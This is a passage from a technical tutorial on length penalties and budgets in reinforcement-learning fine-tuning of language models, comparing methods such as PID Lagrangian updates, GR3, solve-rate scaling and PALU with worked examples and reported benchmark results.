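where e_prev is the excess at the previous step and κ sets the strength of the damping. While answers are over budget but shrinking, e − e_prev is negative, so λ can start to fall before the mean reaches B. In the slow-moving version of the worked example, κ = 0.002 reduces each cycle to about a tenth of the one before, instead of half.

*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) introduced this kind of update for safety constraints, along with an optional third term that reacts when the constrained quantity is rising, before it exceeds the limit. With only the accumulated term, the method is the ordinary update. That term has to stay, because without it a steady violation would never go away.

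Sohrabi and colleagues smooth the error before using it in the proportional part. They tuned their version and several popular optimisers on a small classification problem, and only theirs reached the correct multipliers. Momentum, which speeds up ordinary training, tended to make the oscillations worse. More damping reliably reduced them, so the effect of κ is predictable, but it is still another setting to choose. On the earlier cosine problem, undamped updates either circle the solution or get stuck at an end of the interval.

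A simpler method, the *dual restart*, resets λ to zero as soon as the constraint holds. Sohrabi and colleagues warn that it fails when measurements are noisy or when the solution is exactly at the limit, both of which are normal in preference tuning. One batch of easy prompts would reset the penalty to zero, and the reward model would again push answers to get longer.

Even without a restart, noise moves the multiplier. In the worked example, a batch of 64 prompts rarely contains exactly half factual questions, and this alone gives the batch mean a standard error of 15 tokens. With η = 0.001, an error that large changes λ by nearly 8% and the target length by about 8 tokens. A smaller η or a running average of the batch means reduces these fluctuations but makes λ adjust more slowly.

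#### Targets that training cannot reach

If the budget is lower than the policy can reach, λ keeps rising. Suppose B is 20 tokens and the KL penalty keeps the model's average length from falling below 30. The excess is then 50% at every step, and with η = 0.001, λ rises by 0.5 every thousand steps. As λ grows, the length penalty outweighs the reward, and output quality falls without the policy meeting the limit.

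Ramirez and colleagues point out that a multiplier that never stops growing is a useful sign that the constraint may be impossible to satisfy. The multiplier can also keep growing at first because the step size is too small, so the trainer should check the length as well. If answers are still getting shorter, the run may only need more time. If length has levelled off above B while λ climbs, the budget is too tight for this model and setup. If λ has a ceiling, it can't keep climbing, and the sign is instead that λ stays at the ceiling while answers stay over budget.

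## Setting the budget from a reference answer

A budget on the mean length lets the algorithm decide how to divide that length among the prompts. A trainer who wants more control can give each prompt its own budget, based on the length of a reference answer to that prompt. A question with a one-line reference answer then gets a small budget and a request for an essay gets a large one, without anyone having to sort the prompts by hand.

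### Reference, allowance and charge

In the penalty introduced earlier, α · max(0, len(y) − k · len(y′)), the trainer chooses the comparison answer y′, the ratio k that sets the length budget, and the penalty α for each token over that budget.

The allowance can also be a fixed margin or a number of standard deviations. With references of 60 and 300 tokens, a ratio of 1.2 allows 72 and 360 tokens, while a margin of 50 allows 110 and 350. The margin lets the short answer nearly double in length but lets the long one grow by only a sixth. An allowance based on standard deviations requires several comparison answers to each prompt. It is large where those answers vary in length and almost zero where they are all about equally long.

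Suppose that in the worked example the reference answer is 60 tokens long for the factual question and 300 for the explanation, and the ratio is 1.2.

| | Factual question | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 60 tokens | 300 tokens |
| Allowance | 72 tokens | 360 tokens |
| Reward at the allowance | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| Value of the last token | 0.0014 | 0.0008 |

The last token adds about 1.7 times as much reward on the factual question as on the explanation, so this split of the 432 tokens is not the most efficient. Moving nine tokens from the explanation to the factual answer would raise the mean reward by only 0.001. A budget on the mean length would produce the better split automatically, but there is little to gain when the references are as sensible as these.

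A penalty on only the tokens beyond the allowance is easier to set than a penalty on every token. The reward in this example always rises with length, so each answer grows to its allowance and stops there if the penalty on the next token exceeds the reward it adds. Any α above 0.0014 stops both answers at their allowances. At α = 0.005, the weight that left the explanation empty under a fixed penalty, the lengths are still 72 and 360 tokens. Real training is more difficult, since Singhal and colleagues' PPO runs also failed when they penalised only the tokens beyond a threshold.

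### Where the reference comes from

The length of a human-written answer is the most direct guide to how much a person thought the prompt needed. Some datasets include such an answer for every prompt, such as the Reddit summaries in TL;DR. The reference length stays fixed during training, but the budget then depends on one writer's habits.

The starting model can supply a reference for any prompt. *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) mentions O1-Pruner, whose reward depends on the ratio between the length of the reference model's answer and the length of the new one. For preference tuning, a trainer could sample a few answers per prompt before training and store their mean length. On WebGPT, where PPO raised the mean from 100 tokens to 230, a limit of 1.2 times the starting mean would have allowed about 120. The risk is that the starting answer is too short.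 On the magnet question, the starting model gave one wrong line, and a limit of 1.2 lines would have ruled out PPO's correct explanation.

In preference data, each answer can serve as the reference for the other in its pair. Length-regularised DPO already uses the difference between their lengths, but it counts every extra token, with no allowance. The shorter answer may also be short because it leaves something out.

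A padded reference lets the policy pad its answers too, wherever the reference came from. If someone had padded the 60-token factual reference to 150 tokens, the allowance would be 180 tokens, and the policy would add 108 tokens for a gain of 0.03 in reward. A trainer can check a fixed set of references for padding before training starts.

Using the policy's other samples as the reference requires no extra sampling, because GRPO and similar methods already draw several answers to each prompt. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) includes two baselines that compare answer lengths this way. One measures where each answer's length falls between the shortest and longest in its group, and the other compares answers in pairs and gives more reward to the shorter of two correct ones.

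### Rewards that compare samples to the same prompt

#### Distance from the mean in standard deviations

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, shortened mathematical reasoning with a reward of 0 for a wrong answer and

1 − α · σ( (len(y) − m) / s )

for a correct one. Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of length among the correct samples for that prompt, and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the Bradley-Terry model. With α = 0.2, a correct answer of average length scores 0.90, and one that is a standard deviation longer scores 0.85. Because α is below 1, a correct answer always beats a wrong one, however long it is.

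After 100 training steps, the 7-billion-parameter model used about 50% fewer tokens on GSM8K with similar accuracy, and 30% fewer on MATH with accuracy one point lower. On AIME 2024, the hardest of the three benchmarks, it used 16% fewer tokens and its accuracy rose slightly.

Measuring length in standard deviations makes the penalty depend on how much the policy's answer lengths vary. If the standard deviation s is 20 tokens, being ten tokens above the mean adds 0.024 to the penalty, but if s is 2,000 tokens, it adds 0.00025. When a prompt has exactly two correct samples, each is one standard deviation from the mean, whether they differ by 2 tokens or 2,000. A prompt with one correct sample gives no comparison, because that sample's length is the mean.

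*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* tested this reward on a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 800 steps and found that it made answers to easy problems too short. With α = 0.2, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 83.9% to 60.5%, while answers on AIME still averaged more than 10,000 tokens. Asked to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees, the model wrote one garbled line of working and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i. The paper's explanation is that answers to easy prompts become nearly identical in length, so s shrinks and the penalty for each extra token grows.

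The training algorithm may have made this worse. Reducing α from 0.2 to 0.01 raised accuracy only to 76.0% and barely changed the length. The experiments used GRPO, which divides by the spread of the scores. When every answer in a group is correct, this division cancels α, as in LACONIC. Arora and Zanette's own training subtracted an average but did not divide by the spread.

#### A length reward for easy problems only

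Mu and colleagues apply a *relative length reward* only to problems that the model already solves in at least 75% of its samples. A correct answer to such a problem gains

(m − len(y)) / 500, limited to between −0.5 and 1,

where m is the mean length of the correct samples. An answer 250 tokens above the mean therefore loses the maximum of 0.5, which still leaves it ahead of a wrong answer. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order and would reward longer answers, but the text makes the intention clear.) Problems that the model always solves normally teach GRPO nothing, because all the scores are equal, so this reward puts otherwise wasted samples to use.

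DeepScaleR-1.5B was trained with caps of 8,192 and 4,096 tokens. With the larger cap, average length on four tests fell by 26%, compared with 6% from the cap alone, and accuracy stayed close to the original. With the smaller cap, length fell by 20% and accuracy dropped from 62.8% to 60.8%. Most of that drop came from the easier tests. On MATH-500, answers became 40% shorter and accuracy fell by nearly four points, while on AIME, answers became 11% shorter and accuracy fell by less than half a point.

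Dividing by a fixed 500 tokens, instead of by a standard deviation, should keep the penalty per token constant. But Mu and colleagues also trained with GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, so the penalty per token varies again wherever every sample is correct.

### Group Relative Reward Rescaling

The method in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, called Group Relative Reward Rescaling or GR3, multiplies the reward by a length factor instead of subtracting a penalty:

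R̂ = R / (1 + α · len(y) / L̄).

L̄ is the mean length of all samples for the prompt, right or wrong. With α = 0.33, an answer of average length keeps 75% of its reward, an answer twice as long keeps 60%, and an answer half as long keeps 86%. A wrong answer scores zero at any length, so shortening it doesn't raise its reward. The raw reward must not be negative, since dividing a negative score by a larger number would favour longer answers.

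The method sets α during a short calibration phase at the start of training. For each group, it checks whether an imaginary answer with the group's best reward and average length would have a rescaled reward at least as high as the group's mean. It uses the largest α that passes this check in nearly all groups, for example 99.9%.

Protecting every top-scoring answer would be impossible. GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, so if almost all the answers are correct, some of the longer-than-average ones must score below the mean, however small α is. If all of them are correct, even a hypothetical answer of average length fails the check unless they are all the same length. GR3 therefore drops such groups from training, although these are the groups that Mu and colleagues set out to use.

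#### Results

The experiments used α = 0.33 for mathematics and code and α = 0.00133 for chat. For chat, the training prompts came from Arena, and a Skywork reward model scored the answers. The reward was a sigmoid of the difference between an answer's score and a reference answer's score, which kept it between 0 and 1.

| Model and test | Start: score, tokens | GRPO: score, tokens | GR3: score, tokens |
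|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, AIME 2024 | 52.4, 13,213 | 57.1, 11,079 | 60.1, 7,923 |
| DeepSeek 7B, MATH-500 | 92.1, 3,994 | 92.1, 5,006 | 94.0, 1,764 |
| DeepSeek 7B, LiveCodeBench | 37.7, 11,496 | 42.4, 10,956 | 41.6, 7,504 |
| Qwen3-8B, Arena-Hard | 77.2, 1,171 | 90.6, 2,343 | 92.8, 1,178 |
| Qwen3-4B, AlpacaEval | 40.1, 737 | 33.9, 1,993 | 44.1, 859 |

The chat results are the most relevant to preference tuning. On Arena-Hard, GRPO doubled the length of Qwen3-8B's answers. The judge did not correct for length, so any bias toward long answers would have favoured GRPO. Even so, GR3 matched GRPO's quality gain with almost no increase in length. On AlpacaEval, which does correct for length, Qwen3-4B scored lower after GRPO training than before it. During chat training with GR3, answers first grew and then shrank as quality levelled off.

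The value of α for chat is about 250 times smaller than the one for mathematics. At the chat value, an answer twice the average length loses about 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. This small difference can still matter because GRPO magnifies it when the rewards within a group are close together, as they are when a sigmoid is near its limit.

#### The sweep of penalty strengths

The sweep described earlier, which led to the choice of 0.33, used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and mathematics problems. The table gives averages over four tests and shows MATH-500, the easiest, separately.

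| Setting | Four tests: score, tokens | MATH-500: score, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52.1, 11,770 | 83.9, 5,399 |
| GRPO | 59.6, 10,774 | 85.6, 7,138 |
| GR3, α = 0.10 | 61.5, 7,779 | 88.2, 3,419 |
| GR3, α = 0.20 | 62.4, 7,037 | 88.9, 2,838 |
| GR3, α = 0.33 | 62.2, 5,721 | 89.3, 2,214 |
| GR3, α = 0.50 | 59.9, 5,068 | 87.1, 1,705 |
| GR3, α = 1.00 | 55.1, 3,711 | 83.0, 848 |

At α = 1.00, the model ended slightly below its starting score on MATH-500. At α = 0.33, it used about half as many tokens as GRPO. Every setting from 0.10 to 0.50 matched or beat GRPO, so a rough choice of α would be enough on this task.

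Weakening a length penalty can lower accuracy. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* varied the strength of Arora and Zanette's penalty and two others, and accuracy on four mathematics tests peaked at an intermediate length each time. In the models with the longest responses, the most common answer to a problem was correct more often, but individual samples also differed from that answer more often. The best strength varied between methods and models, so a penalty that compares responses to the same prompt still needs tuning.

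### Graded rewards and small differences in quality

A reward model gives graded scores, and two good answers may score almost the same. Length can then decide which one training encourages. Suppose four answers score 0.58, 0.56, 0.54 and 0.52 and are 130, 100, 90 and 80 tokens long. GR3 with α = 0.3 rescales the rewards to 0.417, 0.431, 0.425 and 0.419. The answer that scored highest before rescaling now ranks last and falls below the group's mean, so the update makes it less probable.

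In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) applied GR3 to stored groups of answers and counted how often this moved an answer from one side of the group's average to the other. With graded rewards from three sources, an average of 11.7% of answers switched sides, compared with 0.3% after they converted the same scores to pass or fail.

They also trained Qwen3-4B on 13,000 open-ended prompts with a Skywork reward model, using GR3 at several strengths. For each model, the table shows how much it kept of the quality gain from training without length control, and how much shorter its answers were.

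| GR3 strength | Quality gain kept | Reduction in length |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.1% | 17.3% |
| 0.2 | 82.8% | 22.9% |
| 0.3 | 75.5% | 32.9% |
| 0.4 | 73.2% | 37.3% |
| 0.5 | 61.3% | 43.2% |
| 0.6 | 45.4% | 49.1% |

All six values of α passed GR3's calibration check in at least 99.9% of groups. Choosing the largest α that passes would therefore have meant using 0.6 or more and losing over half the gain. This shows that the calibration check can't replace a sweep when the rewards are graded. The result is consistent with GR3's own chat results, because even the smallest α here is 75 times the one used there, and the rewards had a different scale.

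*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on a model of the same name, describes a group-relative reward that the company used in preference training. Answers kept growing, mostly in the reasoning that precedes the final answer, which the reward model did not see. NVIDIA gave each sample a shortness score of

1 − (len(y) − shortest) / (longest − shortest),

subtracted the group's average, and added half of the result to a quality reward based on scores from 1 to 5. It did this separately for the reasoning and for the final answer. The shortest sample of each kind earned a further 0.5 if its quality was at or above the group's 80th percentile. Verbosity fell by 30% during training with no loss of accuracy, according to the report, which gives no comparison run.

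This formula has a weakness similar to that of standard deviations. It always puts the shortest and longest samples 0.5 apart, whether their lengths are 100 and 110 tokens or 100 and 1,100. In Weng and colleagues' test, a version with smaller coefficients kept 74.9% of the quality gain while cutting length by 31.6%, about the same as GR3.

#### Keeping length from overruling quality

Weng and colleagues' own method compares the answers on quality first, then adds a length bonus. Only answers with above-average quality can receive the bonus. The reference is the mean length of those better answers, and the bonus grows with how far an answer falls below it. The method does not penalize good answers for being longer. The bonus is larger when the good answers have similar scores, since choosing the shorter one then sacrifices little quality.

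This method cut length by 32.4% and kept 102.0% of the quality gain, averaged over three training runs. With GLM-4.7-Flash, a larger model, it kept 98.4%, while GR3 kept 70.2% at a similar length. These percentages depend heavily on the creative writing test, which accounted for about nine-tenths of Qwen3-4B's average gain. The creative writing score rose further under this method, while the score for following instructions fell by 0.9 points and the score on hard prompts fell by 0.6. GPT-4.1 judged both the creative writing and the hard prompts.

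Preventing length from outweighing quality explains only part of the improvement. When Weng and colleagues cancelled every GR3 update in which length had outweighed quality, but left GR3 otherwise unchanged, the share of the gain kept rose from 75.5% to 86.8%. Their full method also needs a suitable strength, since doubling its main setting shortened answers by 46.0% but kept only 74.1% of the gain.

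### When the reference shrinks with the policy

With a fixed reference, the pressure to shorten an answer stops once the answer is within its allowance. The pressure can continue if answers are instead compared with the group average, because that average falls as the policy's answers get shorter. If every answer becomes half as long, each has the same ratio to the average as before, so a reward based on that ratio still favours the shorter ones.

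The worked example shows when this leads to collapse. Suppose the penalty is α · L/L̄, so that an answer of average length L̄ loses α. The best length is then τ ln(L̄/(ατ)). The policy moves to that length, which becomes the new average, and the process repeats. With α = 0.3, an explanation that starts at 600 tokens settles at 356. With α = 0.4, it shrinks to 403, 323, 279 and 250 tokens in the first four rounds and reaches zero in the thirteenth. Length collapses when α is above 1/e, or about 0.37. Just above that threshold the decline is slow, so a trainer who stopped after four rounds would see only a successful reduction in length.

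GR3 prevents the collapse in this example because it multiplies the reward, and an empty answer would have no reward to multiply. The explanation settles at 470 tokens at α = 0.33, and at 251 even at α = 1. This fits an experiment in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, where subtracting a penalty led to rapid shortening and lower task reward at every strength tried. The protection weakens if very short answers still score fairly well. If an empty answer kept half of the full reward, the explanation would also collapse under GR3 at any α above about 0.30. Graded rewards often have such a floor, which may be another reason why chat needed a much smaller strength than mathematics.

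Results from real training are consistent with this drift but don't separate it from other possible causes. Mu and colleagues stopped at 400 updates because further training hurt performance. They also chose the checkpoint with the shortest answers among those that had lost no more than one point on a validation set. That is a practical safeguard for any moving reference, provided the validation score drops when content is missing.

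#### References that give the pressure a stopping point

Using the shortest correct sample as the target makes drift worse, because that sample may be short by luck. *SmartThinker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a model trained this way, ShorterBetter, which averaged 52.3% accuracy on three mathematics tests, compared with 60.7% before training.

Their own method estimates the length at which a correct answer is most likely. It assumes that lengths follow a bell curve, both among all samples (mean m, standard deviation s) and among the correct ones (m₊ and s₊). If the correct answers vary less in length, the estimate is

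(s² · m₊ − s₊² · m) / (s² − s₊²).

For example, if all samples average 1,200 tokens with a standard deviation of 400, and the correct ones average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 300, the target is 743 tokens. The penalty applies only to correct answers longer than the target, so it stops once no correct answer exceeds that length. Hu and colleagues call the bell-curve assumption "highly idealized", and they estimate both means and both standard deviations from only eight samples per prompt.

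The method also sets the strength for each group to the largest value that keeps every correct answer at or above the group's average score. When all the samples are correct, this strength is zero. Answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way shrank from 9,980 tokens to 5,169, while accuracy rose from 60.7% to 61.9%. With a fixed strength, answers fell to 3,644 tokens and accuracy to 57.5%. During training, the estimated target generally stayed below the actual length, so what happens when answers reach the target remained largely untested. The method needs right-or-wrong labels, which preference data lacks.

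For preference tuning, a simpler remedy is to set a fixed floor for the moving average. Before training, the trainer samples answers from the starting model and stores their length. It then replaces L̄ with the larger of the current average and a set share of that stored length. In the collapsing example with α = 0.4, a floor of 300 tokens makes the explanation's length settle at 264 tokens. The floor can be too low where the starting model's answers were too short.

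## When proper answers differ in length from task to task

A length penalty or budget effectively divides tokens among prompts. The division hardly matters if every prompt needs about the same length, but when some prompts are factual questions and others ask for an explanation, it determines which answers lose content.

### What to hold equal

A trainer can hold the penalty per token, the number of tokens, the ratio of answer length to reference length, or the quality equal across tasks. In the worked example, these options can be compared at the same mean length of 200 tokens. The references are again 60 and 300 tokens long, so a ratio of 1.11 gives that mean.

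| Held equal | Factual question | Explanation | Reward, factual | Reward, explanation | Mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price per token (0.001) | 78 tokens | 322 tokens | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Number of tokens | 200 | 200 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Ratio to the reference | 67 | 333 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Quality | 36 | 364 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A single penalty weight gives the highest mean reward because it allocates tokens to the answers where they add the most reward. When both answers have 200 tokens, the last token adds 0.0018 to the explanation's reward and almost nothing to the factual answer's. Moving tokens from the factual answer to the explanation therefore raises the mean, until the last token adds 0.001 to each answer's reward.

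Dividing the tokens so that both answers are equally good lowers mean reward by 0.05 compared with using a single penalty weight. The factual answer stops at 36 tokens, although one more token there would add ten times as much reward as one more in the explanation. A trainer may still prefer this division, for example to make sure that people who ask for an explanation don't get noticeably worse answers than people who ask for a fact.

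Making a model's answers nearly equal in length across tasks can lower its accuracy on the harder ones. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* reports results for L1-Max, a model trained to keep to a length that the user sets. L1-Max averaged 3,337 tokens on MATH-500 and 4,093 on the much harder AIME 2024, compared with 5,534 and 16,590 for the starting model. Accuracy rose slightly on MATH-500, from 82.1% to 83.5%, but fell from 28.5% to 21.7% on AIME.

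### When rewards do not share a scale

A single penalty weight is best only if a unit of reward is worth the same on every task. In mathematics, the trainer stipulates this by giving every correct answer a reward of 1, so a school sum counts as much as an olympiad problem. A learned reward model doesn't guarantee this, and Weng and colleagues warn that its scores may not mean the same thing from one prompt to the next.

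This happens because the Bradley-Terry model learns only from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, and the difference in their scores measures how consistently annotators agree. The scores differ by 2.2 if 90% of annotators prefer the better answer, but by only 0.4 if 60% do, even if the improvement is just as valuable to the people who ask that kind of question.

Suppose the prompts include two kinds of explanation, both with τ = 200 and equally useful to readers, but the reward model spreads its scores half as widely on the second kind. At a penalty weight of 0.001, the first kind gets 322 tokens and has a real quality of 0.80, while the second gets 183 tokens and has a real quality of 0.60. Changing the weight changes both lengths but leaves the gap at τ ln 2, or 139 tokens, as long as neither answer is empty. A budget on the overall mean length leaves the same gap, because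 it applies one multiplier to both kinds.

Equal token counts avoid the problem because they ignore the scores. An allowance based on a reference mostly avoids it too, if the penalty on tokens beyond the allowance is high enough for both tasks. Another remedy is to give each category of prompt its own mean budget and multiplier. The category with compressed scores then gets half the multiplier and reaches the intended length, but someone has to sort the prompts and choose the budgets.

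### The limit on a single weight

Even with a shared scale, a single weight can make a long task not worth attempting. Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, derive the point at which this happens for questions with right and wrong answers. Let L* be the fewest tokens in which the model can solve a question. A correct answer of that length earns 1 − αL*, while giving up at once earns about 0. Solving the question pays only if

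1 − αL* > 0, which gives α < 1/L*.

For a school problem that takes 200 tokens, the penalty weight must be below 0.005, or the model earns more reward by giving up than by solving it. For a competition problem that takes 5,000 tokens, the weight must be below 0.0002. But at a weight of 0.0002, adding 200 useless tokens to the school answer lowers the reward by only 0.04. Feng and colleagues conclude that a single weight must be either too strong for hard questions or too weak for easy ones.

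The limit is tighter when the model often fails. If it solves a question in a fraction p of its attempts, and every attempt uses L tokens and is penalized for them, the average reward is p − αL. The weight α must stay below p/L to keep this positive. For a 5,000-token problem that the model solves a quarter of the time, that limit is 0.00005.

The same threshold appears in the training signal. Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, work out how GRPO treats a correct answer when only correct answers pay for length. Before GRPO divides by the spread of the scores, their formula gives a correct answer of average length L̄ a push of

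(1 − p)(1 − αL̄).

With two of eight samples correct, an average length L̄ of 4,000 tokens and α = 0.0001, the push toward correct answers is 0.45, compared with 0.75 without a penalty. If α exceeds 1/L̄, the push becomes negative and training makes correct answers less probable.

The case that a weight can be too strong is firmer than the case that it can be too weak. Above the limit, the penalised objective favours giving up. Below it, even a tiny weight favours the shortest correct answer, so "too weak" means only that noise or a KL penalty may outweigh its effect. The argument also depends on a length penalty that grows without bound. If the penalty can never exceed 1, as in Arora and Zanette's reward, a correct answer never scores below a wrong one.

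### Which questions lose accuracy

Peng and colleagues tried penalty strengths of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. On MATH-500, a strength of 0.3 raised accuracy to 86.5%. On AIME 2025, a set of 30 competition problems, accuracy fell from 24.9% to 23.1% as the strength rose. These results are consistent with a penalty that helps on one task hurting on another, but with 16 samples per problem, the AIME drop is only about nine answers out of 480 and could be chance.

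Feng and colleagues found a larger effect when they compared results by difficulty. On MATH-500, which has five difficulty levels, a model trained without either of their method's protections solved 96% of the easiest problems and 7% of the hardest. With both protections, accuracy on the three hardest levels stayed close to the original model's.

Peng and colleagues also trained models with GRPO and an ordinary linear penalty and found the opposite pattern, with performance falling most on the easiest test.

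| DeepScaleR-1.5B | GSM8K: correct, tokens | AIME 2025: correct, tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 86.9%, 1,700 | 31.1%, 8,301 |
| Linear length penalty | 77.2%, 224 | 27.5%, 6,437 |

Answers to school problems lost 87% of their tokens and nearly ten points of accuracy, so the penalty weight was not too weak for them. The probable cause is GRPO's normalisation, which cancels out the size of the weight when all the samples for a question are correct, as happens mostly on easy questions. Trainers who use GRPO should therefore check results on both the easiest and the hardest questions.

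#### Where accuracy peaks

Accuracy can also peak at an intermediate length, as in the results from *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* described earlier. On AIME 2024, the best penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base solved 24.7% of problems with about 6,600 tokens, compared with 19.5% with more than 12,000 tokens without a penalty. Accuracy on code tests showed a similar peak. Truncated answers did not cause the peak in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the only one checked for this, because the peak remained after the limit on answer length during testing was doubled.

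On the harder AIME 2025, the same Qwen model kept improving as its answers got longer, from 13.3% to 21.5% over the whole range of lengths. A smaller Qwen model improved from 27.4% to 35.6%. The study suggests that scores on this test would peak at a length beyond the longest it trained models to produce. One model can therefore need different average lengths for two competitions of the same format.

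He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, argue that harder questions do not always deserve more tokens. They sampled answers from three Qwen3 models and compared the accuracy of answers of different lengths to the same question. Length mattered mainly on questions that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time, where accuracy peaked near the average length of the correct answers. On questions the model nearly always failed, longer attempts did no better.

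Those comparisons alone can't show that length causes errors, because a model may write more when it is already failing to solve a problem. He and colleagues therefore also trained a model with a reward for short answers. On many questions that it had originally solved a quarter to half of the time, accuracy improved as answers got shorter. Longer reasoning had apparently given the model more chances to abandon a correct solution.

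### Scaling the weight by solve rate

The usual remedy is to lower the length penalty's weight on questions the model often gets wrong. GRPO already samples several answers per question, so computing the share that are correct, the *solve rate*, requires no extra sampling.

Feng and colleagues multiply the length charge by 1 − cos(πρ/2), where ρ is the solve rate. The multiplier is 0.08 when a quarter of the samples are correct, 0.29 at half, 0.62 at three quarters and 1 when all are correct. The adaptive length penalty (ALP), one of the methods in the study of optimal reasoning length, uses a simpler rule:

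reward = correctness − α · len(y) · max(ρ, 1/G).

G is the number of samples, and the last term keeps a small charge on questions that the model never solves.

ALP's rule removes the solve rate from the limit derived above, but not the length. If the weight is αρ, trying a question earns ρ − αρL on average, so the limit on α goes from ρ/L back to 1/L. The rule therefore removes the extra danger to questions that the model often fails, but it does not help with long questions that the model always solves.

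#### Results

Feng and colleagues' full method cut a 7-billion-parameter model's answers by 56% on average over four mathematics tests, while accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.5%. Without solve-rate scaling, answers were about as long, but accuracy was 42.5% instead of 52.7% on AIME 2024 and 80.2% instead of 93.1% on MATH-500. Because the lengths nearly match, the accuracy gap is better evidence for the scaling than it would be if one model wrote more. These runs do not test the bound itself. Feng and colleagues measured each answer's length on a scale from the shortest to the longest sample for that question, so the penalty could never exceed 1.

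The method's other protection is to start each sample with the opening of a short correct solution. This prefix is up to 512 tokens long and shrinks to nothing over the first 100 training steps. Removing the prefix also lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, to 45.6%, so solve-rate scaling alone doesn't explain the result.

In Peng and colleagues' experiment, scaling raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 21.9% to 26.5%, while using 7% more tokens. On MATH-500, the fixed and scaled versions were practically tied. Their method compares the lengths of correct answers only with each other, so wrong answers don't affect the length signal.

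*Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) tested a gentler length penalty on a 15-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, code, puzzles, instruction following and function calls. The penalty rises from 0 at 14,000 tokens to 1 at the 16,000-token cap. For correct answers, it is multiplied by the solve rate, the share of samples for that problem that are correct. A correct answer of 15,000 tokens therefore loses 0.5 if every sample is correct, but only 0.125 if a quarter are. Wrong answers and answers cut off by the cap receive the full penalty for their length, without this reduction.

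With the scaled penalty, accuracy on AIME 2025 was 78.3%, compared with 71.7% under the fixed penalty, and answers were only 2% longer. Accuracy on a coding test was 70.8%, compared with 67.7%. Scores on two tests of science and general knowledge rose by 0.9 and 1.7 points, but answers on those tests were about 28% longer.

Pardinas and colleagues also grouped the 30 AIME problems by how often the model with the fixed charge solved them.

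| Solve rate, fixed charge | Problems | Correct: fixed, scaled | Tokens in correct answers: fixed, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | 6 | 10%, 22% | 21,766, 23,259 |
| 25% to 50% | 1 | 30%, 80% | 5,499, 6,310 |
| 50% to 75% | 4 | 60%, 88% | 15,192, 12,320 |
| 75% and above | 19 | 96%, 94% | 6,170, 5,818 |

The model used more tokens on the hardest problems and fewer on the easiest, as intended. But more than half of the net gain in accuracy came from four problems in the third row, where correct answers became shorter. The grouping also favours the scaled penalty on hard problems, because a problem that the first model failed partly through bad luck will tend to show better results in any second run.

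#### Hard but short, easy but long

Solve rate is a sensible guide to length only if the questions a model fails are also the ones that need long answers, and on average they are. *Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that models fail more often as problems and their reference solutions get longer, though the trend has local ups and downs. *DyCon* (2026), which uses answer length as a stand-in for difficulty, also found lower accuracy among longer answers but cautions that a long answer does not necessarily mean a difficult question.

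The single problem in the table's second row is an exception. The model solved it only 30% of the time, yet its correct answers were shorter than those to the easiest group. If the per-token penalty were scaled by solve rate, padding on this problem would receive less than a third of the full penalty. When the model failed, it may have lacked an idea that extra tokens were unlikely to supply.

Easy tasks that need long answers are more dangerous. A model may succeed every time when asked to convert a 2,000-token table into another format. The solve rate is then 1, so the full penalty applies. If the trainer set the full weight at 0.001 per token because most easy answers are short, the correct conversion earns 1 − 0.001 × 2,000 = −1, and the model gets a higher reward for leaving the table out. As training raises the solve rate on such a task, the penalty moves closer to its full weight.

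#### Alternatives that do not equate difficulty with length

He and colleagues used the model's sampled answers to decide, for each question, whether to penalize or reward length. They split the answers into a shorter and a longer half and compared their accuracy. If the shorter half is more accurate, the reward function penalizes length. If the longer half is more accurate, it rewards length, and if they tie, length has no effect. With Qwen3-4B, this cut tokens by 37% compared with the starting model. Across the models they tested, accuracy on a recent competition was up to four points higher than with ordinary GRPO.

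This comparison is noisy with few samples. Suppose a question has eight samples, a solve rate of 50% and no real link between length and accuracy. The two halves will still differ in accuracy 73% of the time, and the reward will then push length in a random direction. The method also applies no pressure when every sample is correct, which is when padding is safest to remove.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses a length term of 1 + α/len(y)^γ, which doesn't depend on solve rates. The term falls steeply while an answer is short and flattens out as the answer grows. With γ = 1, ten extra tokens lower the term about 90 times as much in a 100-token answer as in a 1,000-token one. It therefore barely penalizes extra tokens in long proofs, but it also barely penalizes them in a simple answer that the model has already padded to 1,000 tokens.

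### A performance floor for each question

A trainer can shorten each question's answers until accuracy starts to drop, instead of guessing a penalty weight from the question's difficulty. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* does this with performance-aware length updating (PALU), which holds performance fixed instead of length and gives each question its own length budget.

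A full Lagrangian method would need a multiplier for every question, and each multiplier would need many updates. PALU uses only two states for each question, a full cap on generation length and a reduced one. Every question starts with the full cap of 16,000 tokens. On the next pass through the data, PALU lowers the cap if the question's previous solve rate was at least 0.8, and otherwise resets it to 16,000.

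The size of the cut depends on how widely the correct answers vary in length. In the main experiment, it is the length of the longest correct answer minus the median length. If correct answers to a question run up to 3,000 tokens with a median of 1,300, the cap falls by 1,700. If they are all nearly the same length, the cap barely falls.

The results below come from the same comparison as L1-Max's.

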